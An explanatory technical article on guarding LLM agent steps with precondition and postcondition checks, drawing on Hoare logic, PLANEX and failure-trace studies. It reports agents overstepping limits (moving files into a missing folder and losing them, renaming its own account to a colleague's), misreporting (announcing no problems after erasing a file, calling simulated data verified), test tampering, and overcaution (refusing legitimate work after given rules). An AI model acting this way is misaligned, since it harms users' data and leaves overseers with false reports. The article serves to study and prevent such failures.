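# Precondition and postcondition checks for LLM agents

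## What a check before or after an agent's step consists of

In an agent built on a large language model (LLM), the model picks an action, such as editing a file, updating a database row or sending a message, and ordinary software carries it out. A precondition is a condition that must hold before such a step for the step to make sense or be safe, and a postcondition is one that must hold afterwards if the step did its job. Checking either one means querying the files, the database or the mailbox directly (the *environment state*) instead of relying on what the model has inferred about them. Programmers have written checks like these for half a century, but agents need them for a somewhat different reason than ordinary programs do. The model has information about the environment only through the text that comes back to it, and that text can be incomplete, or the model can misread it.

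In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out Google's command-line coding agent Gemini CLI on Windows, lost a folder of files because the agent did not check that a new folder existed before moving files into it. He had asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move everything inside it to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project", according to WinBuzzer's account in the AI Incident Database, *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025). The agent replied that it could not rename the folder it was running in, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files. It ran `mkdir` for a folder one level up. No folder appeared, but the agent still ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. When Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the changes, it looked for the files in a location that had never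 existed and reported them lost.

It is less clear where the files went than the headlines suggested. Gupta thinks that `move`, given a destination that does not exist, renames the file to that name, so each file overwrote the one before it. He wrote that analysis with an AI's help and said he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line. Readers on Hacker News disputed it. One wrote that `move` does not move several files to a single missing target and prints an error instead. Another pointed out that one file would be left over if Gupta were right, and the transcript shows none. According to Microsoft's documentation, `Move-Item`, the PowerShell version of the command, renames the first item to the missing folder's name and then gives an error.

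The remedy does not depend on who is right about `move`. One postcondition on the `mkdir` step would have stopped the sequence under any of these accounts:

```
Test-Path "..\anuraag_xyz project" -PathType Container   # must return True
```

The line reads the disk without changing anything, and it detects a missing folder whether `mkdir` failed loudly or quietly. In a *loud* failure, the command returns an explicit error, which the model may have overlooked. In a *quiet* failure, it returns a normal-looking result that is wrong. The agent later guessed that the command had failed silently.

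### The agent loop

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that coding agents share. The *harness*, the software around the model, sends the user's task to the model, which has descriptions of the available tools. The model answers with a *tool call*, a structured request to run a command or write a file. The harness may ask the user to approve the call. It then runs the call and passes the result back to the model, which issues the next call. A session can go through hundreds of these turns, and the record of them is called the *trace*.

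The model never accesses the disk directly. Its belief about the disk, loosely speaking, is whatever the text in its context implies, and that belief can be wrong for several reasons. A tool result usually contains what a command printed, which may show little of what the command changed. For example, a software build with a malicious dependency can rewrite the user's shell configuration and still look like any other build in the trace. Another person or program can also change a file after the agent reads it and before the agent writes to it. In long sessions, the harness compacts the context to make room, and some facts are lost.

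A wrong belief can also come from the agent's own earlier step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Each of those turns would have been reasonable if Alex had received the question, but checking the recipient of the last message would have shown that he had not.

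Agents may not notice such a gap by themselves. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Among reports of actual or demonstrated harm that showed the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases. In one report, the agent erased a file and immediately announced that no problems had occurred. People post such reports when something has gone badly, so 68% is not an estimate of how agents behave in general, and newer models may well miss less. But it suggests that an agent's silence after a step is poor evidence that the step worked.

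### Hoare triples and contracts

The standard notation for conditions around a step comes from the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who in 1969 proposed a logic for proving programs correct. In its modern form a Hoare triple is

{P} C {Q}

where C is a command, P the precondition and Q the postcondition. It reads: if P holds when C starts, and C finishes, then Q holds when it finishes. The clause about finishing matters for agents, because the triple promises nothing about a command that hangs or times out.

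Triples chain. From {P} C₁ {Q} and {Q} C₂ {R} one may conclude {P} C₁; C₂ {R}, so the condition in the middle has two jobs: it is what the first command must deliver and what the second one needs. Gupta's case fits this exactly. Let D be the destination folder and F the files to move:

{D does not exist, and the agent may write to its parent folder} `mkdir D` {D is an empty folder}

{D is an empty folder} `move F D` {every file of F is in D, with its contents unchanged}

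The middle condition is "D is an empty folder", and one check of the disk between the two commands tests it as both the first command's postcondition and the second's precondition. The condition includes "empty" because existing files with the same names could also lead to overwriting.

Hoare meant such triples for proofs, worked out from the program text before anyone runs the program. In the 1980s, Bertrand Meyer brought the idea into everyday programming with *design by contract*, which he built into his language Eiffel. An Eiffel routine includes its precondition and postcondition as executable code, so the program can test them as it runs. Meyer made the caller responsible for meeting the precondition and, once it is met, the routine responsible for meeting the postcondition. A violated condition therefore points to a mistake in whichever one was responsible for it.

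That division applies fairly well to agents and helps in choosing what to do next. If a precondition fails, the plan assumes something false about the environment, and repeating the step is unlikely to help until the agent has checked the environment again. If the precondition held but the postcondition fails, the step itself went wrong and the plan may be fine.

### What changes when the caller is a model

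In Meyer's scheme, a programmer reads the contract and writes a call that respects it, and the call stays as written. A model writes a new call each time, so it may meet a precondition on ten runs and fail it on the eleventh, with no change to the code. Wang and colleagues note that a retry may also differ from the first request in content and form, so the usual protections against carrying out the same request twice may not recognise it as a repeat.

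Telling the model about a precondition is no substitute for checking it, because the model may not follow the instruction. The model failed to follow an explicit instruction in 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In 38 of those, it ignored an instruction that was in its context, and in 28 the harness had dropped the instruction while compacting a long session (some reports show both). A better model might fix the first problem but not the second, since it can't follow an instruction that is missing from its context.

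In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the call to the model as the command C in Hoare's triple. The precondition P limits when and with what inputs the program calls the model, and the postcondition Q limits which replies the program accepts. For ordinary code, a proof or a good test suite can give some assurance of Q. For a model's reply, they argue, Q never holds by construction, only where the surrounding program checks it. They rank the ways of imposing a constraint by what can break it. A constraint that exists only in the prompt fails whenever the model errs or an attacker's text overrides it. A constraint checked by code fails only if the check has a bug. The strongest kind removes the capability, for instance by never offering the model a delete tool.

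The conditions in their triple apply before and after the model's reply, whereas the checks in Gupta's case apply before and after a tool acts on the environment. A program needs both. The call to `mkdir` could have passed any reasonable test of the reply (a known tool, a well-formed path) and still not created the folder.

The model can also go wrong after a check returns a correct result. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and found that in 72% of them the trace contained evidence against the agent's error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. An LLM annotated the runs. The 88% also overstates how often agents overlook such evidence, because a sample of failed runs excludes every run in which an agent read the evidence and recovered. Even so, the finding is a strong reason not to build a check that only prints its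 outcome into the context. The harness should itself act on the outcome, withholding the next step if necessary.

### The parts of a guard

A *guard* is a check of the environment state at one step together with what happens if the check does not pass. It has five parts, which for the `mkdir` step might look like this:

| Part | For `mkdir D` |
|---|---|
| Expected condition | D is an empty folder |
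| Probe | List the contents of D |
| Verdict | Holds, fails or unknown |
| Fallback | If it fails, run `mkdir` once more; if unknown, ask the user |
| Limit on attempts | Two |

The expected condition is the part of a check that takes thought. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that shows an agent what each command changed and lets it return to an earlier state. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task. To catch those, the agent also needed a written description of what the state should be.

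A condition can also be present but too weak. Codewhale, a coding agent that Weng and colleagues examined, runs a model's reply as Python if the reply contains a certain kind of code block, without checking whether anyone approved running it. This seems typical. Across 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a model, 82% had checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met the whole contract that the call needed. The 5.3% figure depends on how demanding the reference contracts are, and LLM agents drafted those contracts before humans reviewed them. A follow-up test provides stronger evidence. The team tried to trigger 60 mechanisms behind security-relevant gaps, succeeded with 38, and stopped all 38 with small code changes that enforced the missing condition.

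A *probe* is the read-only query that checks whether the condition holds. It has to get its answer from the environment, so asking the model whether the step worked does not count. Much current software does roughly that, however. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) observe in *Bounded Loops* that in the dominant agent frameworks, a step ends when the agent reports that it has finished. Their alternative is a "gate", a checker that the agent doing the work has no permission to modify. The gate separates only the permissions of worker and checker. They acknowledge that it does not show that the two make unrelated errors, which is a real worry when models write both.

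The *verdict* needs a third value, "unknown", because a probe can fail too. In Gupta's case, the agent wrote afterwards that its security settings kept it from searching outside the project folder, where the new folder was supposed to go. (One Hacker News reader suspected that `mkdir` had failed for the same reason.) A probe under the same restriction would have been unable to tell whether the new folder existed. A two-valued check would still have to report "holds" or "fails". If it reports "holds", the move goes ahead and the files are lost. If it reports "fails", the agent runs `mkdir` again, and the same restriction would block it. The sensible response to "unknown" is to leave the files alone and ask. Bhardwaj and colleagues address a similar problem in checks on finished work. When such a check breaks down, the harness must determine whether the work or the checker is at fault, and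 it does so by looking at which of the two owns the broken file.

A *fallback* is the action that follows a failed or unknown verdict: looking again, retrying, replanning, undoing, asking a person or stopping. If the guard raises a false alarm, the fallback may derail a run that was going well.

In pseudocode, a guarded step can look like this:

```
def check(condition):
    try:
        observed = condition.probe()           # read-only
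    except ProbeError:
        return UNKNOWN
    return HOLDS if condition.expected(observed) else FAILS

def guarded_step(step, pre, post, fallback, limit):
    stage = BEFORE
    for attempt in range(limit):
        if stage == BEFORE:
            verdict = check(pre)
            if verdict == HOLDS:
                run(step)                      # records errors, does not raise
                stage = AFTER
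        if stage == AFTER:
            verdict = check(post)
            if verdict == HOLDS:
                return DONE
        action = fallback(stage, verdict)
        if action == LOOK_AGAIN:
            continue                           # probe again, do not re-run
        elif action == RETRY:
            stage = BEFORE                     # re-check pre, then re-run
        else:
            return action                      # REPLAN, UNDO, ASK or STOP
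    return STOP
```

`LOOK_AGAIN` repeats the probe without repeating the step, so the agent does not send a second payment when the verdict on the first is unknown. The function also continues after `run(step)` when the tool reports an error, because the request may still have taken effect, and only checking the postcondition can establish whether it did.

For Gupta's request, the harness runs `mkdir`, lists D, gets "fails" or "unknown", and returns something other than `DONE`. It does not start the next guarded step, the `move` command.

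The *limit on attempts* looks like a formality and is easy to get wrong once guards interact. Suppose a failure at a late step can send an earlier, finished step back for repair and restore its allowance of attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that if each step has its own repair budget, two steps can go on repairing each other forever, with credit left on both counters. A single repair budget R for the whole run prevents this. If step v may take mᵥ attempts, the run as a whole takes at most

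(R + 1) · Σ mᵥ

attempts. Three steps with three attempts each and two permitted repairs come to at most 27. An operator can work that number out before the run starts, and it may be a reason to allow fewer repairs.

### Earlier forms of the idea

Robotics researchers faced this problem early because a robot's wheels can slip and people can move the furniture. The planner for Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, described every action by its preconditions and by the facts it would make true or false. In 1972 Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described a companion program that monitored these plans as the robot carried them out. Before choosing each action, the program compared the robot's current information with a table of the conditions that each remaining part of the plan relied on. It could repeat an action that had failed, or skip the next few actions if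 some accident had already achieved their purpose.

Software engineering arrived at a similar structure from the side of faulty code. In 1975 Brian Randell published the design of the *recovery block*:

```
ensure   <acceptance test>
by       <primary routine>
else by  <alternate routine>
else     error
```

On entering the block, the system marks a recovery point, then runs the primary routine and the acceptance test. If the test fails, the system restores the state at the recovery point and runs an alternate routine, ideally one that a different programmer has written in a different way. If no alternates remain, the block signals an error to the block that encloses it. This design already has most of the parts of a guard. The acceptance test is a postcondition, the alternates are fallbacks, and the number of alternates limits the number of retries.

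An agent often cannot undo a step that fails its check. Randell's system could restore a program's variables, so each alternate began from a clean state. An agent's steps affect mail servers, payment services and other people's files, and Wang and colleagues note that restoring the agent's own state does not undo those effects. Losses on a local disk can be permanent too. Among the damage reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user got the data back, 40% described a total or partial permanent loss. In such cases an acceptance test can only report the loss, so preventing it requires a check before the step.

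## Using failure traces to choose which steps to check

A run can contain hundreds of tool calls, and a check around every one of them would cost more than time. Each check has some chance of raising a false alarm, and those chances build up. If n checked calls each have an independent probability p of a false alarm, the probability of at least one in the run is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives this formula and tests a guard on 114 recorded multi-agent runs, which average 15 calls each. At p = 2%, about 26% of runs that long would have a false alarm even if nothing went wrong. The list of guards therefore has to be short, and saved traces are the best evidence for choosing them.

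The procedure has four steps:

1. In each failed run, find the earliest deviation that led to the failure.
2. Look for anything the agent could have read, before the failure, that contradicted its belief.
3. Write the condition that this evidence would have tested, and a probe that fetches it.
4. Try the check on saved runs, both successful and failed, and count its hits and its false alarms.

### Finding the earliest deviation

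One agent renamed its own account to "Alex Turner" and then waited 81 turns for the real Alex to reply. A guard on the waiting might end the run after ten turns without a reply, which would save money, but the question would still not have reached Alex. The earliest deviation is the renaming, when the agent should have looked Alex up in the directory.

Wang and colleagues, who discuss that run, traced 95 other failed runs back to their origins. Of these, 88 came from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, two systems that answer research questions. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file reader and a coder, and in CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a team of experts with named roles. In those 88 runs, the fault entered a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom became visible a median of 67% of the run's length later. Across all 95 runs, 42% began with a wrong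 decision that the agent had enough information to avoid. Another 26% began with a fabrication. For example, an agent passed a placeholder to a tool as if it were a real access key, and the tool reported success.

The long gap matters because an uncorrected error keeps creating chances for the run to fail. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple probability model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each later step taken with the error in place has a 5% chance of making the run fail permanently. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if errors are never repaired, compared with about 60% if each step has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error. The numbers are invented, but they show how much difference it can make to catch an error soon after it occurs.

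People do not always agree on where a run went wrong. Human labellers had already marked a "decisive" step in each of the 88 runs, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the failure at that step in 40 runs, at an earlier step in 37 and at a later one in 11. Where they chose an earlier step, the plan or fact sheet usually contained the wrong assumption before the "decisive" step acted on it. Where they chose a later step, the labelled step was usually a mistake that the agents later repaired.

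Harmless mistakes like these are common, so it helps to read each trace in two passes, as Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) did for 170 failed runs in *AgentRx*. They first marked every failure, including those the agent recovered from, and then picked the earliest one it did not recover from. They found 295 failures in 44 Magentic-One runs. Each trace took them between 20 and 24 minutes on average.

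Runs that failed because of a crash should be set aside before anyone reads them for agent errors. In 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs in one public collection, the model provider's content filter crashed the orchestrator, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Labellers had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs, so guards based on their labels would check agents such as the web surfer for a failure that was a crash in the harness.

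If the team can restore the environment exactly, it can also measure where a run became hopeless. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes restarting an agent from saved points in its trace, with the recorded messages and a fresh random seed, and counting how often it succeeds. The "point of no return" is the earliest point where the success rate is below 15% with 95% confidence. Under the usual Wilson formula, the upper limit on the success rate is about 10% if all 24 restarts fail and about 17% if one succeeds, so 24 restarts are enough to identify such a point only if all of them fail.

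The restarted agent gets no new information, so the point of no return is where it can no longer save the run by itself. A guard might still help after that if the damage is reversible, but there will be more to undo.

### What the agent could have read

Wang and colleagues studied 95 runs and found that evidence against the error was available in 68 of them (72%). In 60 of those 68 (88%), the evidence went unused. In 41 of the 60, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on anyway. For instance, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already there when the fault entered, so a check before the step could in principle have used it.

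In 29 runs (31%), an agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a deviation. Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the deviated state and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop came back in another form. Like the 88%, the lack of full recoveries is partly due to studying only failed runs. Still, when a guard's check fails, the harness should show the model the observed value and mark the old belief as wrong, because a bare instruction to try again leaves that belief in place.

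For each run, the annotator also judged which kinds of control would have detected the deviation and could have acted on it. The annotator could choose several kinds for the same run but marked only one as the most direct.

| Control | Share of runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% | 11 |
| Task contract fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
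| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 |
| Rule for stalls and stopping | 40% | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Policy on permitted actions | 32% | 3 |
| Tests | 21% | 8 |
| Coordination protocol between agents | 19% | 4 |
| Keeping untrusted information apart | 4% | 1 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1% | 0 |

The third row is closest to a guard. The second row is nearly as relevant, because many expected conditions come from a contract that states the goal and the permitted actions. Checkpoints do badly, perhaps because a checkpoint alone detects nothing. In a separate judgement, restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule, and a restored agent would have repeated it.

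This table is more useful for choosing which control to try first than for predicting how much that control will help. Anthropic's Claude model annotated all the runs, and Wang and colleagues report no human check of its annotations beyond the comparison with the labelled steps. Nobody re-ran the agents with any of the controls in place. The judge's 74% follows largely from its definition, since a judge that reads unused evidence will cover nearly every run that has some. The tasks were question answering and programming in sandboxes, and in 92 of the runs no action touched a shared or outside system. The table therefore contains almost no evidence about payments, messages or production databases.

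### Loud and quiet failures

Measuring how often agents notice a given kind of fault requires injecting faults on purpose, because ordinary traces contain only the faults that happened to occur. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) did this in 24 multi-step tasks from an established function-calling benchmark, with simulated environments such as file systems, trading accounts and travel bookings. Each trial had one fault or none. Three of the four kinds of fault were loud, meaning that the call returned an error: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the quiet kind, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60% or a list with an item missing. Another model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgement matched a human's in 86% of the 92 trials that both coded.

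Over 1,920 trials, agents noticed 91.3% of the loud failures and 58.8% of the quiet ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the calls that had gone well, so part of the 58.8% may come from a general tendency to report problems. Detection rates for the three loud faults were within half a percentage point of one another, even though the faults call for different responses. The agents seem to have been reacting to the presence of an error message, regardless of its content.

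Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each as an ordinary model and as a reasoning variant, which generates extended reasoning before it answers. The reasoning variants detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and reached the right end state about equally often. Three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. The difference in detection was clearest for Qwen3, and DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

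Kraishan also tried a simple remedy, adding a line to the prompt that told the agent to check after every call whether the result was what it expected. He tested this only on the two Claude models, where detection of quiet failures went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

All six models are smaller or older than the best ones now available, so the exact percentages may not hold for those. But the gap between loud and quiet failures persists in somewhat stronger models. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ToolMaze, a benchmark with 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. A chosen tool returns either an error or a plausible wrong value, and the fault either disappears on a second try or is permanent. The table shows the average share of faults the agents recovered from when their prompt warned them about tool failures.

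| | Loud | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent fault | 38% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when the tools worked, but without the warning it completed only about 6% when a fault was quiet. With the warning, it completed 28% of tasks with a temporary quiet fault, and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 7% to 43%. These gains qualify Kraishan's null result. The ToolMaze prompt included a warning that tools might fail and a list of ways to recover, whereas Kraishan only added a line requesting a check, and the models were also different. A specific warning is easy to add and probably worth including, but even Gemini, which improved the most, stayed well below the 71% it reached with working tools.

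The failures that Barke and colleagues annotated are consistent with this. By their percentages, a malformed tool call was the critical failure in only one of the 170 runs, while a misread tool result was the critical failure in 52. Agents may well have made many more malformed calls, but such a call usually returns an error, and the agent can correct it. A guard that only looks for error messages therefore mostly duplicates what the agent already does. Checks are more useful on steps whose results look normal even when they are wrong.

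In Kraishan's results, however, trials with a quiet fault ended in the same environment state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, nearly as often as two fault-free runs matched each other (63.3%). A wrong value that the agent only reads changes what it tells the user but not the environment. A guard on a read is therefore most useful when the value goes into a report that someone will rely on or into a later write.

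### Writing the condition and trying it on old runs

In the Alex Turner run, the evidence that the agent overlooked was the recipient of its message. The condition follows directly:

```
def reached_colleague(message_id, account_id):
    message = chat.get(message_id)            # read-only
    return message.recipient_id == account_id
```

The function compares account numbers because the agent had renamed its own account "Alex Turner", so a check that only searched for that name among the people in the conversation would have passed. The harness needs to look up Alex's number before the run starts, since a later search by name might find two accounts. An earlier guard would have prevented the renaming by testing, before any change to a user account, whether the task allows such changes.

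The easiest way to test a new condition is to evaluate it on recorded traces, without running the agent again. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports such a test of five rules on published recordings of agents under attack. The rules flagged 71.8% of the harmful runs in one collection and 70.1% of one model's harmful runs in another, but they also flagged 29.3% of benign runs. Most of the detection came from treating certain types of action as risky. Finer rules would have needed approvals and timestamps, which the recordings rarely contained. A team that wants to derive guards from its traces should therefore log those fields from the start, along with the identifiers that its probes compare. For example, nobody could test the function above on the trace in the Alex Turner case if that trace held only the displayed names.

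The timing of a check also matters. In the second collection, the rules triggered a warning before the harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks. A later warning can help with diagnosis but not prevention, so warnings before and after the call should be counted separately.

Suppose a check fires in time in 12 of 40 failed runs and also fires in 4 of 200 successful ones, for a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. If one run in ten fails in normal use, 1,000 runs will produce 30 useful alarms and 18 false ones, so more than a third of the alarms will interrupt a run that would have succeeded anyway. The four successful runs are worth reading before counting them as false alarms, because the agent may have made a real mistake and recovered from it.

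Checks raise false alarms on cases that look suspicious but are harmless, and saved runs may contain few of these. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) addresses this by constructing pairs of scenarios to test guards that block an action when data has changed since the agent read it. In one scenario the change makes the action wrong, and in the other it makes no difference. A guard that blocks the action in both can detect the change but hasn't determined whether it matters.

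Recorded traces can show that a check would have fired, but finding out whether the run would then have succeeded requires executing the steps again. *VERSE* (2026) describes replays of about 300 successful and 300 failed coding traces, each in a fresh container with the project at its original commit. One experiment removed steps from a failed trace and kept the shorter version only if it still failed the same tests, which is another way to find the steps that a failure depends on. The repair experiment counted a repair only if a second replay also solved the task. A second replay is a sensible precaution for guards too, because a single success after adding a guard may be luck. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in different states more than a third of the time.

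### Deriving rules by program

Barke and colleagues spent 62.5 hours reading and annotating 170 traces, and they built AgentRx to automate much of this work. It takes a failed trace, the descriptions of the agent's tools and any policy the agent had to follow. A model writes some constraints once, from the tool descriptions and the policy, and others at each step, from the run so far. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and an assertion that must then be true. Code checks the assertion where possible, and a model checks it otherwise.

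In one run, a shop's agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint that counted the options in the tool's response and got a different number. AgentRx logs such violations with their evidence, and a second model uses the log to choose the step where the run became unrecoverable.

The log of violations helps more on some systems than on others. On retail tasks, the judging model found the exact step in 42.7% of runs with the log and 29.9% without it. On Magentic-One runs, it found the step in 34.1% with the log and 32.6% without it. AgentRx cost $0.18 per trace in the cheaper of its two modes, compared with $0.05 for the judging model alone. At this accuracy, its output is useful for deciding where a person should start reading a trace, but it isn't reliable enough to justify adding a guard without that reading.

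AgentRx can also mistake a later symptom for the original error. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned its next steps as if a PDF had downloaded when it had not. AgentRx attributed the failure to a content-filter block at step 51, long after the real error. A postcondition that checked whether the file existed would have caught the error immediately.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, condensed many traces into a few general rules. From 461 failure traces of coding agents they derived 15 rules, each with five fields. A rule against tampering with tests, for example, might read:

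| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| When | The task is to fix source code, and a test exposes the bug |
| DoNot | Change the test's assertion to get past the failure |
| Unless | The task explicitly asks for a correction to the test |
| Instead | Fix the code and run the test again |
| ApplyAt | Editing the project and validating the result |

The "Unless" field is meant to prevent false alarms, and it is the field people most easily forget when they write guards by hand. When merging rules, Dai and Wang let a general rule absorb a specific one only if doing so restricted no additional legitimate work.

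When Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the rules on 100 tasks that had played no part in deriving them, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share that fully succeeded rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. However, the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, which it had never done without the rules. Every task contained a deliberate trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the rules would interfere with ordinary work. The reviewers could also tell which runs had the rules. The rules are text in the agent's context, with no code to enforce them, so someone still has to write the probe to turn one into a guard.

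Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, use traces to estimate how likely a run is to become unsafe. A person first chooses a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each moment of a trace then becomes a combination of these facts, and a program counts how often one combination follows another. In the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and 31 times the next state had the stove on, which gives a probability of 31/184, or about 17%. To avoid treating everything absent from the traces as impossible, ProbGuard can add one to the count of every transition that makes physical sense:

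P(s → s′) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k(s))

Here n(s, s′) is the number of times state s′ followed state s, n(s) is the number of transitions out of s, and k(s) is the number of possible next states. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses this chain to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes when that probability drops below a threshold.

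ProbGuard's results depend heavily on the threshold. On recordings of safe driving by an autonomous-vehicle system (which does not use an LLM), it raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, but raised them in 75% of cases at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. In simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 cut unsafe runs from 40.6% to 2.6%, but also cut completed tasks from 59.4% to 10.4%. When ProbGuard warned the agent at the same threshold instead of stopping it, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and 47.7% of tasks were completed.

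Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from 30 traces, although they calculated that a formal guarantee would need at least 185. The chain also omits anything that the chosen facts don't cover, such as a pan left on the stove earlier. The structure of the chain may be more useful than its probabilities for choosing guards. In the stove example, leaving the kitchen with the stove on leads directly to the dangerous state, so leaving the kitchen is the step that needs a precondition.

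### Ranking the steps

All this usually produces more candidate checks than an agent can carry. A simple way to rank them is by the loss that each kind of deviation causes when nothing is guarding the step:

expected loss per run = f · u · c

where f is how often the step deviates, u is the share of those deviations that the agent misses, and c is the cost of a missed one. The traces supply f. The quietness of the failure determines u, and until a team has its own figures, Kraishan's results suggest roughly 0.4 for quiet failures and 0.1 for loud ones. Harm and reversibility both go into c: if someone can undo the damage, c is the cost of undoing it, and otherwise it is the whole loss.

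With invented numbers, three steps might compare like this:

| Step and deviation | f | u | c | Loss per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice: wrong amount | 1 in 500 | 0.4 | $2,000 | $1,600 |
| Reading a stock level: outdated value, quoted to a customer | 1 in 20 | 0.4 | $20 | $400 |
| Running the tests: timeout | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | $5 | $50 |

The payment step is the first priority for a check, although it fails least often. The timeout is the most frequent failure in the traces, but it probably doesn't need a check.

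The formula underrates serious failures that the traces do not contain. If steps were ranked using only the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, payments and outgoing messages would score close to zero, because the agents in those runs rarely had the chance to pay for anything or send a message. A step that could do serious, irreversible harm and gives no error when it goes wrong should therefore be checked before it runs, whatever its record in the traces. The formula can then rank the remaining steps. If a failure gives no error but is reversible, a check after the step is often enough, as long as it runs before anything else depends on the result.

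## Writing the check before a step

Writing a precondition starts with listing what the step assumes about its environment, because even a short command relies on several unstated facts. For example, `python reproduce.py` works only if the machine has Python, the current folder contains `reproduce.py`, and every module the script imports exists and defines the names the script takes from it. The assumptions depend on the operation as well as the object. Reading a file requires the file to exist, while creating one requires only its parent folder.

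A list of facts to check before a step can grow longer than anyone wants to check. A fact is worth checking if the step would go wrong without it, or if a later step depends on it and no step in between will make it true.

### Working backwards through a plan

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes how PLANEX, the program that monitored the robot Shakey, identified these facts with a *triangle table*. In the paper's example, the robot is in room R1 and has to fetch a box from room R2 through door D1. The plan has two actions, going through the door and then pushing the box back through it. Each row lists facts that should hold at one point in the plan, and each column shows where they come from.

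| Point in the plan | True from the start | Made true by going | Made true by pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before going | Robot in R1; D1 connects R1 and R2 | | |
| Before pushing | Box in R2; D1 connects R1 and R2 | Robot in R2 | |
| At the end | | | Box in R1; (robot in R1) |

The last fact is in brackets because PLANEX doesn't need to check it. The goal is only to have the box in R1, wherever the robot ends up.

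The facts that the rest of the plan needs at a given point are in that point's row and all the rows below it, in the columns for the start and for actions already carried out. Before the push, these entries are three facts: the box is in R2, the robot is in R2, and D1 connects the rooms. Before the robot sets off, they are the whole first column, which includes the box being in R2. The robot could go through the door if the box were elsewhere, but the trip would be pointless.

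After each action, PLANEX tests these sets of facts in reverse order, starting with the goal, and continues from the first set that holds. If a person has already pushed the box into R1, the goal holds and the robot stops. If the robot is still in R1 because its wheels slipped, only the set for the start of the plan holds, so the robot tries to go through the door again. If someone has moved the box to a third room, no set holds and the robot needs a new plan.

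A program can calculate the same sets by working backwards from the goal:

needed(i) = pre(i) ∪ (needed(i + 1) − adds(i))

Here pre(i) is what step i requires, adds(i) is what it makes true, and the set needed after the last step is the goal. Suppose an agent has to build version 2.1 of a software package, upload it to a public registry, and send users an email that links to the release notes. The formula gives these checks:

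| Next step | Facts to check |
|---|---|
| Build | The source code is ready; the registry has no version 2.1; the release notes are online |
| Upload | The package file exists; the registry has no version 2.1; the release notes are online |
| Email | The registry has version 2.1; the release notes are online |

Only the email uses the release notes, but the formula lists them from the beginning because no step in the plan writes them. This matters if the agent cannot withdraw an upload. The build also produces a log file, but the table omits it because no later step reads it.

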